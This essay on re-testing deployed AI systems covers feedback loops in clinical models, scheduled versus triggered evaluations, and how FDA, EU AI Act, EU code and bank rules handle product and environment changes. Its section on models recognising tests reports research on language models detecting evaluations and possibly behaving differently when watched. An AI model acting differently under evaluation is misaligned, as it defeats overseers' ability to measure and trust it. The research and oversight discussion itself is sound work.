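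Better thresholds are only part of the solution. One broken data feed can set off separate alarms for a dozen features, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists merging these duplicates and deciding which team owns an alert as open problems. An operator can make progress on both by attaching to every alarm a named person, a first action, and a record of what that person found. An alarm that has fired 20 times without leading to any action needs a new threshold or should be removed.

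### When predictions change the outcomes

Some systems' predictions help cause or prevent the events they predict, which makes the checked results misleading. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls a model a "victim of its own success" when it looks worse because doctors used its alerts to prevent what it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients as likely to go into septic shock, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of those cases. The share of alerts followed by shock falls from 60 to 30 per cent, so the model looks half as good.

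Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a model whose accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent and the apparent share of correct alerts by about 65 per cent. An alarm on either figure could lead a hospital to abandon a model that was saving lives. They propose a correction:

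$$\text{true share of correct alerts} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)},$$

where $P(D \mid A)$ is the observed share of alerts followed by the bad outcome, $P(A)$ is the share of patients flagged, and $CE$ is the model's effect on the overall rate of that outcome. In the example, the alerts prevent 30 cases per 1,000 patients, so $CE$ is −0.03 and the formula gives 0.30 + 0.03/0.10, or 60 per cent. The difficulty is in knowing $CE$. The hospital needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, free of hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm that it has one.

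Hospitals could instead withhold alerts from a random group of patients, but that becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts. Or they could judge the model only on patients who received no extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if patients are compared with others at the same predicted risk and the way doctors choose whom to treat meets certain conditions. Monitoring this way becomes slow when doctors trust the model too much, because few high-risk patients then go untreated, which leaves little data for checking the model.

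The opposite error, in which a model harms people without setting off an alarm, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner, as the model predicted. The model's ability to tell the two groups apart improves, so no accuracy alarm will go off. The operator of a model that people act on should therefore check what happened to the people as well as whether the predictions were right, both after any alarm and periodically when there has been none.

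### When a model recognises the test

A re-test can also mislead if the model behaves differently during it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently when they recognise one.

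The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, though not always in the same direction. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing explicit statements such as "this is a test" had at most a small effect on answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but examines the behaviour in depth in only one model. Some evaluators already take the problem seriously, and Kaplan mentions one who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

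Little of this research concerns ordinary competence, and there is no good evidence that a refund assistant would decide requests more carefully in a test. But such an effect could still affect the crossed re-test, because a new version may recognise the old tasks more easily than the old version did. The simplest protection is to make the test resemble normal use, with real requests in their usual format, and to compare the score with the results from a checked sample of live requests. If the assistant scores 95 per cent in the test and 87 per cent on similar live requests, the operator should rely on the live figure.

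OpenAI has tried a version of this before releasing models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying past conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays gave a better forecast than the previous model's record. The study concerns misbehaviour, not competence, and OpenAI still recommends traditional tests for dangers too rare to appear in a sample of traffic.

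### Triggers and fixed intervals

Conlon and colleagues argue against reassessing at fixed intervals because it wastes effort when nothing has changed. This argument is persuasive for a robot that needs 46 seconds to reassess and may meet an obstacle at any moment, but less so for a refund desk, where a trigger can respond only to what the monitor observes. A rule change that doesn't affect the inputs, a gap in the original test, a self-fulfilling prediction and a monitor that someone has switched off all fail to trigger an alarm, so each looks the same as a healthy system.

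A scheduled test can find these problems, but slowly. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day and tests are $T$ days apart, it lasts $T/2$ days on average. With a cost of $c$ per test, $\lambda$ harmful changes a day and a loss of $\ell$ for each day that one continues, the average daily cost and the cheapest interval are

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda \ell T}{2}, \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}.$$

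A scheduled test costs the retailer £1,500, because the assistant keeps working while staff check it. With one harmful change a year and a loss of £1,200 a day, the best interval between tests is about 30 days. If a monitor promptly detects 80 per cent of harmful changes, the scheduled tests have to find only the rest, and the best interval lengthens to about 68 days. With a good monitor, the retailer can therefore test less often, but it still needs scheduled tests.

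The scheduled test has to use current requests and current rules, because the old fixed test set would detect only changes in the system.

A *re-evaluation trigger* is any observation that the operator has agreed in advance will require a new test. Triggers are essential where harm builds up faster than any practical testing schedule could catch it, as when cars enter closed lanes. They needn't be statistical, and the most reliable ones are known events, such as a new model, a new tool, a new return policy or a first request about furniture. The operator doesn't have to infer these events from data, but whoever makes the change needs to tell whoever runs the tests.

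## Which laws, standards and company policies require re-testing?

Operators can choose when to re-test, but laws, standards and developers' published policies already set some triggers. Most of these rules define a change to the product more precisely than a change in the conditions around it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that such rules can miss. In a study of past mammograms, a software update to the X-ray equipment altered the images, and an AI system's recall rate, the share of women it would have called back for more tests, tripled. The AI needed new decision thresholds to suit the new images. But nobody had changed the AI itself, so a rule that requires re-testing only when the AI changes would not have applied.

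### Medical devices in the United States

The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is burdensome for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA can authorise future modifications as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024). In the notice announcing its guidance on these plans, the FDA (2024) recommends that a plan describe each intended modification and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement it. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025.

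Suppose the maker of the mammogram system plans to set new thresholds for each version of the scanner software. It commits to testing them on 2,000 images with known diagnoses, and to releasing them only if the system still finds at least 90 per cent of the cancers. It has to run that test only if it decides to change the thresholds. Installing new scanner software at a hospital doesn't modify the AI, so it doesn't by itself require a new application.

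Someone also has to notice that the scanner has new software. Rotalinti and colleagues report that emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring after release, while regulators use audits and reporting duties to check that it has suitable processes. Hospital staff will usually know about the scanner update first, so the manufacturer depends on them to report it.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation. The request created no new duty.

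### The EU AI Act

The main testing duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to a text that the European Commission has not yet updated for amendments made in July 2026. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

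Recital 128, an explanatory note to the Act, covers any change that may affect a system's compliance, such as a new operating system, and any change in its intended purpose. The Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to a change "to an AI system" that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment. New scanner software at a hospital is therefore not a substantial modification of the AI that reads the scans. Changes to systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them in advance, much like changes covered by the FDA's plans.

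Even for changes to the product, the boundary can be unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. CERRE finds other changes harder to classify:

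- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the supplier's own settings page.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whether a change requires reassessment depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment. A provider that describes the permitted changes broadly will have to reassess less often, so CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

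CERRE's second case involves several systems in one hospital. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. A's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. If A now rates 100 patients in every 1,000 as high-risk instead of 150, 50 patients lose the more sensitive alarm settings although their health is the same, and C may miss some who deteriorate. A's update has shifted the inputs to C, which is another company's product. However, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because A's update was planned and C itself has not changed.

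The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with such shifts through monitoring. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and evaluate whether it still complies. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to Chapter IX, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A tripled recall rate would clearly be relevant, whatever the cause. But the article requires monitoring in proportion to the risk and sets no level at which the provider must test again. The repair could also have legal consequences that the shift did not. If the provider did not foresee the need for new thresholds, changing them might count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

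None of this yet binds providers of high-risk systems in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2026 without falling under these rules as long as the tool's design stayed the same, even if the applicants and the jobs had changed greatly.

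### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Commission could enforce the Act's underlying obligations from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

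Before releasing a model, a provider that signs the code must write a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This list resembles a written capability envelope, but it covers safety rather than competence.

The provider must update the report, and redo the parts of the risk assessment that no longer fit, if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its explanation. The code's examples include changes both to the model and to its surroundings:

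- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model differently, or building it into different products.
- It or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were misleading, or better methods of testing have appeared.

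If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must have the new assessment and report ready before customers get the new version. If use has shifted, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. To detect such shifts, it must monitor the model after release, for example by collecting user feedback, following public forums and giving outside evaluators free access.

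The code also requires a provider to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. During the drafting, companies objected that six-monthly reports would waste safety engineers' time on redundant documents. The final text partly meets this objection by exempting a model whose abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The exemption doesn't mention changes in use, so the six-month rule gives less protection against environment shift than it appears to. A material change in use does still require a separate update.

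Between full assessments, the provider runs quicker tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These trigger points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, computing power per answer, or what the model can act on.

### Driverless cars and bank models

UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, starts from the assumptions behind the original test. The company writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It then attaches *safety performance indicators* to the argument's claims and assumptions. Each indicator has a limit, and crossing it is evidence that a claim is false.

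Suppose a robotaxi company's safety case assumes that remote staff answer 99 per cent of cars' requests within 15 seconds. If they manage only 96 per cent during a small power cut, the assumption has failed, and the company has to either improve the service or revise the safety case. It doesn't matter whether the fleet grew, the staff shrank or a software update made the cars send more requests. Tracking an indicator like this during small outages might have shown Waymo, before the San Francisco blackout, that its support team could not keep up with a larger fleet.

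The method's main advantage over the other schemes is that it treats product changes and environment shifts alike. But it works only for assumptions that someone has written down and can measure, and the company chooses the limits. If nobody thought to include closed freeway lanes, no indicator would cover them. A regulator can still step in afterwards, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

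Guidance for American banks has the most explicit list of changes in a model's environment. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, describes monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. A bank that finds a persistent deviation beyond its own thresholds may need to adjust or rebuild the model. This also applies to models bought from a supplier, even when the bank can't see the code.

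However, the guidance is weak as a requirement. It replaced a 2011 document that called for a review of each model at least once a year, but sets no interval of its own. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that handles customers' disputes. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about the excluded systems.

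| Scheme | Change to the product | Change in the environment | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The plan lists each permitted change and its test | Does not by itself require a new application | Manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment | The provider must monitor performance, but no level triggers a re-test | Provider, with data from deployers |
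| EU code of practice | New assessment before the release of a material change | A "material" change in use counts, with no figure and a looser deadline | Model provider |
| UL 4600 | Counts if it undermines the safety case | Counts if an indicator crosses its limit | Company responsible for the safety case |
| US bank guidance | The bank decides how much to validate | Changes in clients, products, data and markets count, with no figure or interval | Bank |

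None of the five applies to the retailer's refund assistant. Refund decisions are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a decline in their accuracy is not a systemic risk under the code. NIST AI 800-4 doesn't set a trigger for re-testing either. The retailer therefore has to write its own, and its contract with the supplier can require notice of any change to the model.

### What frontier developers have promised

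Developers of the most capable models have published policies on when they will repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities. The early versions set numerical thresholds, especially for *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic had set this interval at three months in its first policy and lengthened it to avoid rushed tests.

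OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures differ by a factor of three, which suggests that neither came from an agreed theory of how fast dangerous abilities grow. A compute threshold also misses gains made after training, such as when someone gives a model better tools or more time to think. The time limits in the other two policies were partly meant to catch such gains.

OpenAI's second version, of April 2025, relies more on judgement. It covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, which the company can discover only by observing the model. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier report on its capabilities no longer applies as a result. The EU code combines all four kinds of trigger: time, compute, new methods of use and observed behaviour. It has become a template for company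 policies, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their criteria for updating their frameworks, but lets them choose those criteria.

These policies are designed to detect whether a model has become more dangerous, so they test for increases in ability, whereas operators usually worry about decreases. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 added compute, so none would have reached a compute threshold.

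### Should the triggers be numbers?

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that the operator has to commit to it before seeing the result. A retailer that promised to re-test after a "material" decline can look at an accuracy of 88 per cent and decide that the decline is not material. If it had promised to re-test when accuracy fell below 90 per cent, it would have to re-test, and an outsider could check whether it had. Rotalinti and colleagues, who present the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, support setting thresholds for the size of a change in advance, with a lower one for a warning and a higher one for action. A sudden change can pass both thresholds almost at once, while a slow one may stay below them for years, leaving time to plan a repair.

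The same group also explains why one number can't be used for every task. More false alarms can be acceptable in a screening system, because they mainly create extra work, but even a small rise in missed cases may be dangerous in a system that decides which patients need urgent care. An increase of one percentage point in errors could mean ten more wrong refunds in every 1,000 decisions, or ten more missed emergencies. The right measure also depends on the task, and might be how well the model ranks patients, how accurate its probabilities are, or how many people would receive different treatment.

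Operators can also meet a numerical threshold without fulfilling its purpose, even if they don't intend to cheat. Suppose the retailer must re-test if accuracy in its monthly sample falls below 90 per cent. Complex requests have risen to 40 per cent of the total, so true accuracy is 86.8 per cent. If staff fill only a quarter of the sample with complex requests, perhaps because they take longer to check, measured accuracy is 91 per cent and no re-test is triggered.

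Splitting a change into small steps has the same effect. Suppose the rule requires a full evaluation when an update lowers accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and three updates in a row each lower it by 1.5. Accuracy falls from 95.2 to 90.7 per cent without a full evaluation. Comparing each version with the last one that passed a full evaluation would trigger a re-test at the second update.

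Both loopholes come from how the operator measures, so a regulator could close them without setting one threshold for every task. It could require each operator to declare its threshold, sampling method and reference version before deployment, and to justify any later change. Operators need some freedom to make changes because, as Rotalinti and colleagues point out, the consequences of drift may become clear only after a delay. But an operator could also relax its threshold just before crossing it, so someone else should approve the change.
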